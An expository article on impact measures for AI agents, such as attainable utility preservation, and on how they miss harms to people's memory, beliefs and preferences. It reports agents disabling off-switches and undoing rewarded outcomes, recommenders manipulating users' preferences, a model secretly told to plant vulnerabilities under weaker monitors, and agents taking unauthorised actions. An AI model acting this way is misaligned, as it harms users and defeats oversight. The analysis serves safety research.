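# Impact Measures and Harms to Minds That an Agent's World Model Does Not Represent

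## How impact measures score side effects

An impact measure is a penalty that designers add to an AI agent's objective and that grows with the side effects of the agent's actions. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect reward. Designers can usually describe a task, but they cannot list everything the agent should leave alone while doing it. The best-known impact measures score an action by how much it changes what the agent could achieve afterward. This way, designers do not have to specify which changes are bad, but the penalty depends on the agent's world model.

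A household robot that carries cups from the living room to the kitchen is an example of an *agent*. A *state* is the situation at one moment, in as much detail as the robot tracks, including where the robot is, which cups remain, and whether the vase on the side table is whole. An *action* is anything the robot can do in one time step, including nothing (a *no-op*). A *reward function* $R$ assigns a number to each state and action, such as 1 when a cup arrives in the kitchen and 0 otherwise. The robot uses its internal *world model* to predict the results of its actions. With a world model and a reward function, it can compute a *Q-value*, $Q_R(s,a)$, which is the total reward it could collect under $R$ by taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then acting as well as possible for $R$. A discount factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, makes later reward count for less.

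$R$ does not have to describe the robot's actual job. The robot can have a Q-value for "keep flowers in the vase" even if it never arranges flowers, and that value drops sharply once the vase breaks. Impact measures use changes like this to score side effects.

Suppose a person is now sitting in the armchair, and over some weeks the robot's chatter makes her less sure of her own memory or nudges her into wanting things she did not want before. If the world model tracks where she sits but not what she remembers or prefers, it represents the situations before and after as the same state. The question is whether an impact measure can penalise this change, either directly or through other effects of the harm that appear in the robot's predictions, and what designers could do if it cannot.

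### Baseline, deviation and weight

Any measure of impact has to compare the actual course of events with some other one. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, wrote the agent's total reward at each step as

$$r(s_t,a_t)-\beta\cdot d(s_{t+1};\,s'_{t+1}).$$

Here $r$ is the task reward and $s'$ is the *baseline*, the state the world would be in under a reference course of events. The *deviation measure* $d$ is the distance between the actual state and the baseline, and $\beta$ is the *penalty weight*. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) fits most published proposals into the same template.

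Krakovna and colleagues use the example of making an omelette to explain why impact measures subtract a penalty instead of imposing a simpler ban. A ban on irreversible change would stop the robot from ever cracking an egg. With a suitable $\beta$, the large reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty for breaking the eggs, but the second or two saved by driving through a vase does not outweigh the penalty for breaking it.

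Using the agent's starting state as the baseline, the obvious choice, fails when anything else changes the world, because the agent can be penalised for changes it did not cause. In one gridworld (a toy environment of squares on a board), a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a customer. Once he eats it, the agent can no longer return the world to its starting state. Agents with a starting-state baseline and a deviation measure sensitive enough to detect this loss took the dish off the belt to prevent it.

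Comparing the outcome with a world in which the agent never acted removes that incentive but creates one to undo what the agent was rewarded for doing, which Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting. They put a vase on the belt and rewarded the agent for lifting it off before it fell from the end. The vase breaks in the do-nothing world, so the rescued vase counts as a deviation for as long as it stays whole. Under most versions of the penalty, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break.

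Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced the *stepwise inaction* baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that same step. This counts an effect once, when the agent causes it, and gives a no-op no penalty. Comparing only the present states would miss delayed effects, because a vase that the agent has just set down on a moving belt is still intact. To detect such effects, the measure predicts what would follow in each branch if the agent then stayed idle, and compares the outcomes. The comparison therefore omits any consequence that the world model does not predict.

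Even this baseline can be a poor reference point. For an agent driving a car on a winding road, doing nothing means a crash, so spilling coffee over the seats carries no penalty by comparison. Lindner and colleagues relay a case in which offsetting would be welcome. An agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase in the hall unless the agent shuts the door. The agent is penalised for the vase when it opens the door, whether or not it shuts it afterwards, so the penalty gives it no reason to do so. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) still describes doing nothing as the usual reference point in the literature.

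Distance needs a definition too. One candidate is how hard it would be to get back to the baseline state. That number reaches its maximum as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, so a hundred broken vases cost no more than one. *Relative reachability*, which Krakovna and colleagues proposed in its place, is the average loss, over all states, in how easily the agent could reach each of them:

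$$\mathrm{RR}(s,s')=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{z}\max\big\{0,\;\mathrm{Reach}(s';z)-\mathrm{Reach}(s;z)\big\}.$$

Here $s$ is the actual state, $s'$ is the baseline, and $z$ runs over all $N$ states. $\mathrm{Reach}(x;y)$ is 1 when $x$ and $y$ are the same state, decreases as the number of steps on the best route from $x$ to $y$ grows, and is 0 when no route exists. In a test with a crate in the agent's way, pushing the crate into a corner makes more states unreachable than pushing it aside. Agents with this measure took the longer, safer path, while agents with the cruder measure pushed the crate into the corner under every choice of baseline.

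A deviation measure also depends on how detailed the state description is. Lindner and colleagues note that in a chaotic world almost any movement eventually changes the weather, so an agent that tracks fine detail is penalized for every action and ends up doing nothing. They report a suggestion from Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein, who wrote an early paper on low-impact AI, that states should use coarser features. In their example, an agent that forecasts demand for an online shop does better with broad aggregates than with a separate model of each customer. This is sensible advice for forecasting, but it also amounts to deliberately leaving individual people out of the state.

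The penalty's weight is also hard to set. Designers usually start it high, where the agent does nothing, and lower it until the agent does something useful. Lindner and colleagues warn that the useful range can be so narrow that a fixed step skips it, and the agent goes from doing nothing to doing damage. *RLVP* (2026), which concerns a different kind of training penalty, shows the extreme case, in which the task reward is removed and only the penalty remains. Success fell to zero in every training run.

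### The attainable utility penalty

*Attainable utility preservation* (AUP), the method that Turner and colleagues built on the stepwise baseline, replaces states with goals. The designer supplies a set of *auxiliary goals*, reward functions $R_1,\dots,R_n$ that serve only to compute the penalty and do not direct the task. The *attainable utility* of a goal is how well the agent could achieve it from its present position if it tried. Writing $Q_i$ for the Q-value under $R_i$ and $\varnothing$ for the no-op, the penalty for action $a$ in state $s$ is

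$$\text{Penalty}(s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|.$$

The units of the auxiliary goals are arbitrary, so Turner and colleagues divide by the total attainable utility under the no-op, $\text{Scale}(s)=\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)$, which works when the auxiliary rewards are positive. Write $p(s,a)$ for the penalty after that division. The agent then maximises

$$R(s,a)-\lambda\,p(s,a),$$

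with $\lambda$ in the role that $\beta$ played above. They read $\lambda$ loosely as the designer's belief about how badly the task reward might be misspecified. Relative reachability is roughly the special case with one auxiliary goal per state, "be in this state", and a penalty on losses only.

Back to the robot, cup in hand. It can drive straight through the side table and the vase, or go round. Treat each route as a single action, and take three auxiliary goals with made-up values:

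| Auxiliary goal | Q, no-op | Q, through | Q, round | Change, through | Change, round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep flowers in the vase | 10 | 0 | 9.9 | 10 | 0.1 |
| Keep the floor clean | 8 | 6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Sit on the charging dock | 6 | 6.3 | 5.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Total | 24 | | | 12.3 | 0.4 |

Dividing by 24 gives a scaled penalty of about 0.51 for the quick route through the vase and 0.017 for the detour. Suppose the task reward is 1 for the quick route and 0.9 for the detour. With $\lambda=0.67$, the default in the 2019 experiments, the quick route scores $1-0.67\times0.51\approx0.66$ and the detour scores $0.9-0.67\times0.017\approx0.89$, so the robot takes the detour. It would do the same for any $\lambda$ above about 0.20, but with a smaller $\lambda$ it would take the quick route and break the vase.

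Oddly, the formula penalizes gains in attainable utility as well as losses. Driving through the table leaves the robot closer to its charging dock, and this gain adds exactly as much to the penalty as the equal loss on the detour. The formula penalizes gains to discourage the robot from avoiding shutdown. Suppose the designers are about to switch the robot off. If it does nothing, its attainable utility for almost every goal drops to zero, while hiding in a cupboard keeps it high. Compared with the no-op, hiding produces only gains, so a penalty on losses alone would not count against it.

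This protection can also discourage beneficial changes. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI system running a chemical plant that finds a free way to remove carbon dioxide from the air. A penalty on all impact, good or bad, discourages the system from using it. Some later designs have gone back to counting only losses. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025), for example, keeps the stepwise baseline and averages only the decreases.

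None of the three goals in the table is about the vase's owner, so there needs to be a reason why the robot's ability to keep flowers in the vase should stand in for her interest in not losing it. Turner and colleagues offer one by treating reward design as a repeated game. The designers write a reward function, the agent optimises it, and the designers see what went wrong and correct the function. A mistake does lasting damage only if the agent can no longer do well by the corrected function, as when it has broken factory equipment that stays broken after the correction. The impact measure should therefore protect the agent's ability to optimise the *correct* reward function, the one the designers would write if they got everything right.

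Nobody can include the correct objective among the auxiliary goals, because nobody knows what it is. But an agent's abilities to achieve different goals tend to change together. Spilt paint interferes with every objective that involves a clean floor, and the correct objective is probably one of them. If whatever hurts the correct goal also hurts many others, the damage will show up in a handful of arbitrary goals. AUP is therefore value-agnostic, meaning that it needs no information about what people want. A later theorem gives this idea some support by showing that attainable utility never changes for one goal alone. On one reading, AUP really tracks the agent's power.

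This assumes that the correct reward function, like the auxiliary ones, assigns numbers to the agent's states and actions, so two situations that share a state get the same number. If the states leave out the memory of the woman in the armchair, no reward function defined over them can depend on whether she still trusts it. Preserving the agent's ability to optimise "the correct function" therefore does not obviously preserve her memory or her trust in it.

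### Gridworlds and SafeLife

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five gridworlds, each with one behavior for the agent to avoid: shoving a crate into a corner, bumping into a pacing human, disabling its own off-switch, rescuing a vase and then putting it back on the belt, and blocking a pallet on its way to a human. They used 30 auxiliary goals and made each one by drawing a random number between 0 and 1 for every state.

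An ordinary learner with no penalty shoved the crate into the corner, hit the human and disabled the switch. AUP, with a perfect model and predictions nine steps ahead, got the best outcome in all five worlds. Changing any one design choice broke something:

| Version | Worlds failed |
|---|---|
| Full AUP | none |
| Penalty on losses only | off-switch |
| Never-acted baseline | vase |
| Starting-state baseline | off-switch, pallet |
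| No model to predict ahead | off-switch |
| Relative reachability (never-acted baseline, losses only) | off-switch, vase |

The failure without a model shows how a large effect can produce a small penalty. Suppose the only auxiliary goal is "stay switched on", which gives a reward of 1 per step, with $\gamma=0.996$. Disabling the switch now has a Q-value of $1/(1-\gamma)=250$. Doing nothing now has a Q-value of 249, because a Q-value is calculated assuming the agent acts optimally afterwards, which for this goal means disabling the switch one step later. The penalty is the difference, 1. It would have been 250 if disabling the switch were compared with an actual shutdown.

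It was more surprising that five random goals were enough in the crate world. If an agent's abilities to achieve different goals were unrelated, one would expect to need an enormous number of random goals before finding one that resembled "don't have side effects", so Turner and colleagues take this result as evidence that those abilities are correlated. It is decent evidence for small worlds. The worlds tested had a few dozen states and one possible side effect each, and their "human" is an object that disappears on contact.

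*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) uses SafeLife, a set of tasks based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many live neighbours they have. The agent sees a 25-by-25-cell window and can move and create or destroy cells. It earns reward for growing grey cells in marked areas or removing red ones. The levels also contain fragile green patterns that do not affect the reward. The side-effect score is the distance between the arrangement of green cells at the end of an episode and the arrangement that would have resulted without the agent.

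SafeLife has billions of states, too many for an agent to learn a goal that assigns each one a random number, so the researchers derived the auxiliary goal from observations instead. For the first 100,000 steps, the agent moved at random while they collected the frames it saw, shrank them and reduced the colours to intensities. They used these frames to train an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code from which it can roughly reconstruct the image. The code was a single number, which they used as the auxiliary reward. Over the next million steps, another network learned Q-values for this reward. The agent then trained on its task with the AUP penalty for another 3.9 million steps in the standard setup, while $\lambda$ rose from 0.001 to 0.1.

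They compared the result with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, trained on the task reward alone:

| Task | Side effects, as a share of PPO's | Reward compared with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Grow grey cells, easy levels | 28% | higher |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | equal |
| Grow grey cells, more green patterns | 63% | lower |
| Grow grey cells, random cell spawners | 39% | 111% |

A single learned goal, not picked by hand, therefore reduced side effects in all four tasks, though the reasons are less clear. Sets of four or eight auxiliary goals did worse than one, which surprised the researchers because it reversed the gridworld pattern. This may be partly because their networks learned the richer goals badly. A cruder method, which penalized any cell that differed from its starting state, left fewer side effects than AUP in two of the tasks where little moved by itself. It earned less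 reward in those tasks, and usually earned none when there were random spawners.

The 2020 paper opens with examples of side effects that include "content recommenders which radicalize their users", but its experiments measured effects on green cells. Nothing in SafeLife or the gridworlds has a memory, belief or preference that an agent could alter, so the results are not evidence either way about effects on minds. The learned goal does give a concrete example of dependence on representation. Its reward is computed from a shrunken picture, so a change that doesn't alter any of these pictures doesn't affect that reward.

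### AUP and language-model agents

The clearest recent descendant of AUP is the method of Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*. They list three limits of the original: it needs optimal Q-values for every auxiliary goal, it offers no principled way to set $\lambda$, and it gives no guarantee about how often things go wrong. They keep the shape of the penalty and swap the Q-values for arbitrary scores:

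$$\Delta(s,a)=\sum_i\big|q_i(s,a)-q_i(s,a_0(s))\big|.$$

Each $q_i$ is an "overseer", which can be a smaller language model instructed to look for something in particular, and $a_0(s)$ is a cautious default action. After each step, a controller updates the weight to $\lambda_{t+1}=\lambda_t+\eta(\ell_t-\alpha)$, where $\ell_t$ is the observed harm, $\alpha$ is the rate of harm the user will tolerate and $\eta$ is a step size. With $\alpha=0.1$ and $\eta=0.3$, a harmful step raises $\lambda$ by 0.27 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.03. Overman and Bayati prove that the average harm settles at or below $\alpha$, whatever sequence of situations the agent meets.

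One experiment tested the method on 300 real software bugs. A Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent wrote three patches for each bug, and half the time it had secret instructions to plant a vulnerability in the most thorough one. Ten copies of Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model, scored the patches. When the method was calibrated to a 5% target, 5.0% of the chosen patches contained a vulnerability, compared with 55% without oversight. But the share of bugs fixed fell by about half, from 29% to 14.3%, which is not far above the 12% achieved by always choosing the most minimal patch.

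In *Hero of Kendrickstone*, one of the text adventures in an ethics benchmark called MACHIAVELLI, a 10% target produced 10.9% violations, compared with 21.5% without oversight, and the agent kept most of its reward. Another experiment compared the calibrated agent with one that used AUP with a fixed weight, in a gridworld whose wildlife comes and goes with the seasons. In summer the fixed-weight agent did more harm and waited more than the calibrated one. In winter it did less harm but barely explored. The comparison shows only one run per season, so it is more an illustration than a measurement.

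Two conditions in this work matter for harms that nobody represents. The proof requires every action other than the default to change at least one overseer's score. Overman and Bayati also show that a weight of $B/\kappa$ is enough to rule out harm if every harmful action has a penalty of at least $\kappa$ and no action beats the default by more than $B$ in task utility. As $\kappa$ shrinks towards zero, the required weight grows without limit, and no weight can rule out a harmful action that changes no score. The controller responds only to harm that someone records, so it treats a step with unrecorded harm as safe and lowers $\lambda$ a little further.

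Arbitrary scores can capture side effects that Q-values miss. One of the five overseers in the text adventures scored respect for other people's autonomy and consent, so manipulating a character could raise the penalty even if it didn't change what the agent could achieve. But the characters were fictional, and another language model counted the violations.

Most other work on language-model agents has moved away from penalties of this kind. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) traces the shift from reinforcement-learning penalties to evaluation-time tests and guards that block risky tool calls. OpenAI relies partly on written guidance, and its *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes agents that fill in unstated details "while carefully controlling real-world side effects". *From Emergence to Reversibility* (2026) treats AUP as a tool for protecting one agent's future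 options and calls for theoretical results about the options that a human supervisor keeps across many agents.

Side effects are easier to count now than they were in SafeLife. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 201 office tasks to each of eleven models from the GPT-5.4 and Claude 4.6 generation. It checked every change they made to emails, calendars and support tickets against a list of what the user had authorised. The models made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that completed the task. Rates for individual models ranged from 5.5% to 25.9%. When a request was ambiguous, the models acted without asking 38.8% of the time, despite instructions to ask.

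These are side effects in the ordinary sense, and an agent's success score does not reflect them. However, the benchmark measures only whether a change was authorised, not its consequences. An email that frightened its reader into a bad decision would not count as a side effect if the user had asked for it.

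## What counts as harm to a mind, and four ways a measure can miss it

An email that frightens its reader into a bad decision harms her even if the user authorised it. An agent can change a person's *capacities* (memory, attention, judgement), *beliefs*, *preferences* and *experience* (how things feel to her from moment to moment). Separating these four helps specify what a measure should catch in such a case.

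Most of these appear in a list by Alex Turner, who led the AUP papers and posts on the Alignment Forum as TurnTrout. He had once thought that impact was closely related to changes in the identities of objects, as when a vase becomes a heap of shards. In *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact*, TurnTrout (2019) gave himself three minutes to find events that matter to people but that a measure based on that idea would score as small. He found ten, seven of which happen to someone's mind or senses. In each of the seven, the person is still the same object, so the measure would register almost nothing. The list is evidence against an idea Turner had already dropped, not against AUP, but it provides good test cases for any impact measure.

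| Kind of change | From Turner's list | The woman in the armchair | What people usually judge it by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacities | losing much of one's episodic memory (memory of past events); losing one's sight | cannot recall last week | what she could do before |
| Beliefs | none | thinks she left the stove on when she did not | the facts |
| Preferences | a pill that makes murder seem acceptable; caring only about the present moment | no longer wants to see her friends | disputed |
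| Experience | heartbreak; torture; severe dizziness | is anxious all afternoon | how it feels to her |

The boundaries between the four are not sharp. The pill belongs under beliefs if moral views are beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes gaslighting as making someone doubt her own judgement so that she relies on the manipulator's advice. Gaslighting therefore starts with a false belief and ends with her losing the use of a capacity. Still, the last column of the table is a reason to keep the four separate. When preferences change, the standard one would naturally use to judge the change has itself changed.

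### When a changed preference is a harm

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes an AI system that can either show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob has two possible *cognitive states*, which include his preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how he evaluates the system's actions. In his natural state, he values each step of being left alone at 10 and each step of conspiracy content at −100. Once he is a conspiracy theorist, he values being left alone at −100 and conspiracy content at 100. Suppose the system maximises the sum of Bob's evaluations, using the values he holds at each step. If it plans two steps ahead, it leaves him alone, because that earns 20 and influencing him earns 0. If it plans three steps ahead, it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, because that earns 100 and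 leaving him alone earns 30.

In a contrasting example, Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and does not want her AI personal trainer to nudge her into exercising. If it nudges her anyway, she becomes energised and starts to want nudges, even for times when she will be tired again. Carroll and colleagues give Diana the same numbers and transitions as Bob. Many people would say that the system harmed Bob and helped Diana, but the two cases are mathematically identical. Carroll and colleagues respond to the objection that the description must omit something important by arguing that designers will find it very hard in practice to elicit and represent everything important. So without further information, even a measure that tracked preferences perfectly would have to penalise both changes or neither.

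That information might concern how the change came about. Good teachers and cults both change what people care about, so *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) separates permissible preference change from manipulation. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) adds that people have preferences about how their preferences change. They generally welcome self-development, in which they change their own preferences by gathering knowledge or experience, whereas manipulation is done by someone else without their permission.

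The philosopher Michael Klenk has a more exact proposal, which he calls the indifference view (Klenk 2024, *Rethinking Manipulation*). On this view, manipulation is influence that aims at some effect on a person, where the aim of revealing reasons to her does not explain the choice of means. A politician who offers voters sound arguments only because they win votes is still manipulating them. So is a recommender system that picks whichever video will keep someone watching, whether or not she has any reason to watch it. Klenk requires a function, not an intention, so the view can apply to software whether or not software can intend anything.

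In the main rival account in digital ethics, Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as *hidden* influence, which the target is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, grants that this definition fits ordinary usage and separates manipulation from persuasion and coercion, which are both open. But he gives examples of manipulation that is not hidden. A father keeps telling his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she visits New York, until she cancels the trip out of guilt. A man competing for a promotion drinks in front of his rival, a recovering alcoholic, and offers her drinks without hiding his purpose.

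These examples seem to show that manipulation need not be hidden. The hidden cases may still be the most worrying for an impact measure, because the target cannot report them. Klenk's view may have the opposite weakness, covering too much. One open problem he lists is how to avoid classing all generative AI systems as manipulative.

Neither account defines harm. Suppose the robot announces every turn only so that nobody trips over it, and the noise happens to wear down the woman's confidence in her memory. She is worse off, but the robot has not manipulated her in Klenk's sense. Manipulation can also leave its target no worse off, or even better off. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) mentions paternalistic nudges as a possible case, such as making organ donation the default on a form. An impact measure therefore needs accounts of both harm and legitimate influence.

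### Harm as a comparison

The most widely held definition of harm is the *counterfactual comparative account*, on which an action harms someone if she would have been better off, on balance, had the agent not performed it. LSE's *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026), a notice of a new paper in which the philosopher Adam Wingårdh criticises such accounts, still calls them dominant.

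In 2022, Richens, Beard and Thompson, in *Counterfactual harm*, turned the account into a formula. For an action $a$ in context $x$ with outcome $y$, the harm relative to a default action $\bar a$ is

$$h(a,x,y)=\sum_{y^*}P(Y_{\bar a}=y^*\mid a,x,y)\,\max\{0,\;U(\bar a,x,y^*)-U(a,x,y)\}.$$

Here $y^*$ ranges over the outcomes the default action might have produced, given what actually happened, and $U$ is the affected person's utility function.

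In their example, a disease kills half of untreated patients. One drug cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover on their own. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. Both drugs therefore leave 80% of patients alive. The first harms nobody, but half of the patients killed by the second would have lived without treatment. With a utility of 1 for survival and 0 for death, the second drug's expected harm is $0.2\times0.5=0.1$. Because the survival rates are identical, detecting this difference requires a causal model of what would have happened to the same patients without treatment.

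Richens and colleagues also prove a broader result, in the preprint of *Counterfactual harm* (2022), about any objective that depends only on the context, the action and the outcome, including one learned from users' feedback. If the person cares enough about outcomes, there is some change in how actions lead to outcomes after which the best policy for that objective does needless harm, even if the agent retrains.

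The formula works like an impact measure that counts only losses relative to the default action. The agent subtracts the weighted harm from its objective. Unlike AUP, the formula uses the affected person's utility, $U$. A loss of memory can therefore count as harm even if it leaves all the robot's own prospects unchanged, provided the causal model includes her memory and her utility depends on it.

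The choice of baseline causes problems here too. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* points out that comparing a person with her own initial state implies that any significant change is harmful, though people change constantly without AI. Carroll and colleagues instead compare her with how she would have developed if the system had done nothing. But this comparison can miss a harm when the person would have ended up just as badly off anyway. In an example from *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), Batman dies of a heart attack, but a cannonball would have killed him if the heart attack had not. On the counterfactual account, the heart attack did not harm him, because he would have died either way.

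The same could happen to a mind. If the robot destroys the woman's trust in her memory in the morning, and a telephone scammer would have done so that afternoon, the robot causes almost no counterfactual harm. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* instead sets a fixed default level of utility and counts an event as harmful when it causes the person to end up below that level. Richens and colleagues object that this definition sometimes classifies harmless actions as harmful and is too hard to compute for all but simple models.

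A deeper difficulty is that the formula uses a single $U$, which the action itself may change. Someone who has swallowed Turner's pill will not complain about its effects. The pill is fictional, but *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports an experiment in which chatbots moved people's moral judgements in a chosen direction. Carroll and colleagues describe a milder case. Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant, trained to maximise her future satisfaction, instead soothes her worries about her health, and she ends up eating badly and feeling content. She now endorses what the assistant did, although it would have horrified her when she made the request.

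In Bob's example, the measured harm depends heavily on the choice of $U$. The action is three steps of conspiracy content, and the default is doing nothing. By his natural values, the content is worth −300 and being left alone is worth 30, so the harm is 330. By the conspiracy theorist's values, the content is worth 300 and being left alone is worth −300, so the harm is zero and the benefit is 600.

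Using the earlier values gives the answer most people want for Bob. But by the same standard, the trainer that got Diana off the couch counts as harmful, and people can be held to the values they started with. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot trained on the initial wishes of Charlie, who endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot would encourage those patterns, even if Charlie would have come to question them on his own. A stricter rule allows only behaviour that every version of the person prefers to inaction, but for Bob and Diana that rules out everything except inaction. Carroll and colleagues compare eight such objectives and find that each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical.

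Philosophical theories of welfare also differ on these cases. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* considers whether it is worse for someone if her desires are swapped for easily satisfied ones. On "preference-affecting" views, it is worse, because satisfying the preferences people already have is valuable but creating new ones to satisfy is not. Another position is that her welfare can't be compared across such different attitudes.

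In assessing real conversations, *Who's in Charge?* (2026) treats a user as having learned something if she reflects on a chatbot's view, integrates it thoughtfully and feels that it represents her own values, even if she changed her position. It does not treat regret over an action that turned out badly as a sign of distorted values. These rules are sensible for reading transcripts, but a thorough enough change in a user's values would also change what feels authentic to her.

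None of this casts much doubt on the clear cases. A woman who has lost a year of memories is worse off by the values she had before and, in most cases, by the values she has now. But someone has to decide which changes in preferences are acceptable, and any penalty on such changes will depend on that decision.

### Four ways to miss a harm

Suppose the robot's action clearly harms the woman's mind, and that harm is the only difference between the world after the action and the world after a no-op. In an AUP-style penalty, sensors produce readings, the world model turns those readings into a state, and each auxiliary goal has an attainable utility in that state. The harm can affect the penalty only if it makes a difference at every step, and that difference must also mean what the designers think it means.

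The harm is *unobserved* if no sensor reading differs between the two cases, either at the time or as far ahead as the robot looks. For example, the woman forgets a holiday she took last year but sits in the same chair and never mentions it in the robot's hearing. The remedy is new evidence, such as a memory test or a question about the holiday. A larger model trained on the same readings could not learn about this loss from them. A robot that already knew a lot about people might predict the loss from its own behaviour, but no reading would confirm or correct the prediction.

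The harm is *unrepresented* if the readings differ but the world model maps them to the same state. Suppose the woman asks the same question three times in ten minutes. The microphone picks this up, but the software keeps only her position. The model itself has to change, because another microphone would feed the same software and a new auxiliary goal could not tell the merged situations apart either. In a note to his 2019 post, TurnTrout says an ontology is acceptable as long as it can represent what you care about. He rules out one that treats everything as a single state, but a model can be much more detailed than that and still omit her memory.

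A harm is *unscored* if the model distinguishes the two states but every auxiliary goal has the same attainable utility in both. The robot might track how confused the woman is so that it can choose words she will understand, while its auxiliary goals concern only flowers, the floor and the charging dock. If her confusion doesn't affect how well it could achieve any of these goals, the penalty is zero. The next section gives the formal test. The designers need to add a goal that depends on her confusion, but they don't need to change the sensors or the model. Overman and Bayati's overseer for autonomy and consent is such an addition.

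The harm is *misread* if an auxiliary goal is meant to track the woman's mind but relies on evidence that the harm also alters. Suppose the designers add the goal "she rates her memory highly". Before the harm, she can recall nine of ten recent events and rates her memory at 8 out of 10. Afterwards, she can recall only five but still rates it at 8, because she does not know what she has forgotten. If the robot could obtain the same ratings with or without the harm, this goal adds nothing to the penalty. If the harm made higher ratings attainable, standard AUP would penalise the gain, but a version that counts only losses would not.

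John Wentworth's comment under Turner's post shows why this failure is hard to avoid. He argues that people's goals refer to things in their own model of the world, and that those things need not exist. Someone who believes in ghosts may care whether the ghosts are happy. An AI that preserves what this person *expects* to achieve can do so by deceiving him about the ghosts, and it is unclear what preserving the ghosts' actual happiness would involve. Turner replied with the example of a driver who would realise, if she kept thinking, that she was about to go over a cliff. The realisation would lower her estimate of what she can achieve, so an AI protecting that estimate has a reason to distract her.

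Detecting a misread harm requires evidence that the harm does not affect, such as a recall test marked against a diary she wrote earlier, or the account of a friend who has had no contact with the robot. Asking her more often or in more detail does not help if every answer depends on the same damaged memory. When a designer finds that a harm is unscored, the easiest repair is to add a goal based on what the person says about herself. This is risky because, if the harm also changes what she says, it becomes a misread harm and the measure only appears to cover her.

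## When a change to a mind adds nothing to the penalty

A harm that the world model leaves out and a harm that no auxiliary goal scores escape AUP for the same mathematical reason. The argument has four premises:

1. AUP's penalty for an action depends only on how much the action changes the agent's attainable utility for the auxiliary goals, compared with a no-op.
2. Every auxiliary goal is a function of the agent's descriptions of the world, so two real situations with the same description earn the same auxiliary reward.
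3. Some actions harm a person's mind but otherwise have the same effects as a no-op, and the agent's description omits the harm.
4. Two real situations with the same description have the same chances of leading to each later description, whatever the agent does.

It follows that these actions have a penalty of zero.

The first premise follows from the definition of AUP, but the other three are open to dispute. A capable agent may model people in detail, in which case its descriptions would not omit the harm. A person with impaired judgement may put up less resistance, which would change the agent's prospects. The second premise does not hold for Turner's original 2018 version of AUP, which defines goals over the agent's actions and observations rather than over descriptions of states.

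### A care robot and a resident

Suppose a care robot visits a resident of a nursing home. The robot is either beside her chair or on its charging dock across the room, and her judgement is either intact or impaired, which makes four real states. The robot's model keeps only the robot's position. Writing $\phi$ for the map from real states to descriptions,

$$\phi(\text{chair, intact})=\phi(\text{chair, impaired})=\text{chair},$$

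and likewise for the dock.

When the robot is beside the chair, it can stay silent (the no-op), cross the room, or contradict the resident by telling her that something she correctly remembers never happened. One contradiction permanently impairs her judgement, which is faster than in real life but keeps the arithmetic short. She cannot send the robot away or switch it off, so her judgement does not affect where it can go.

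One auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for each step the robot spends on the dock, and the other gives 1 for each step beside the chair. With $\gamma=0.9$, a reward of 1 on every step forever is worth 10. A robot beside the chair can reach the dock in one step, so its attainable utility for the dock goal is $0.9\times10=9$. If it first stays silent for one step, that value falls to $0.9\times9=8.1$. Contradicting the resident also takes one step and leaves the robot in the same place, so the value is again 8.1.

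| Auxiliary goal | Q, stay silent | Q, contradict | Q, cross the room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be on the dock | 8.1 | 8.1 | 9 |
| Be beside the chair | 10 | 10 | 9.1 |
| Penalty (before scaling) | 0 | 0 | 1.8 |

The impact measure penalizes the robot for rolling across the room but not for ruining the resident's judgement. If the task reward includes even 0.01 for ending an argument about whether she has had her tablets, contradicting her scores higher than staying silent at every value of $\lambda$.

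### Equal descriptions, equal values

The same result holds for any number of states and goals, provided that $\phi$ is a *bisimulation*. Robert Givan, Thomas Dean and Matthew Greig adapted this idea from the theory of concurrent programs to decision problems in 2003. Let $P(s'\mid s,a)$ be the chance that action $a$ in real state $s$ leads to real state $s'$. Then $\phi$ is a bisimulation for the auxiliary goals if their rewards depend only on $\phi(s)$ and if, whenever $\phi(s)=\phi(t)$,

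$$\sum_{s':\,\phi(s')=x}P(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_{s':\,\phi(s')=x}P(s'\mid t,a)$$

for every action $a$ and every description $x$. In other words, two states with the same description must have the same chance of leading to each next description.

One standard way to calculate attainable utility is to value every state at zero and then look ahead one more step at a time. Each round is called a *Bellman update*:

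$$V_{k+1}(s)=R_i(\phi(s))+\gamma\max_a\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V_k(s').$$

Here $V_k(s)$ is the most reward the agent can expect to collect for auxiliary goal $R_i$ in $k$ steps, starting from $s$.

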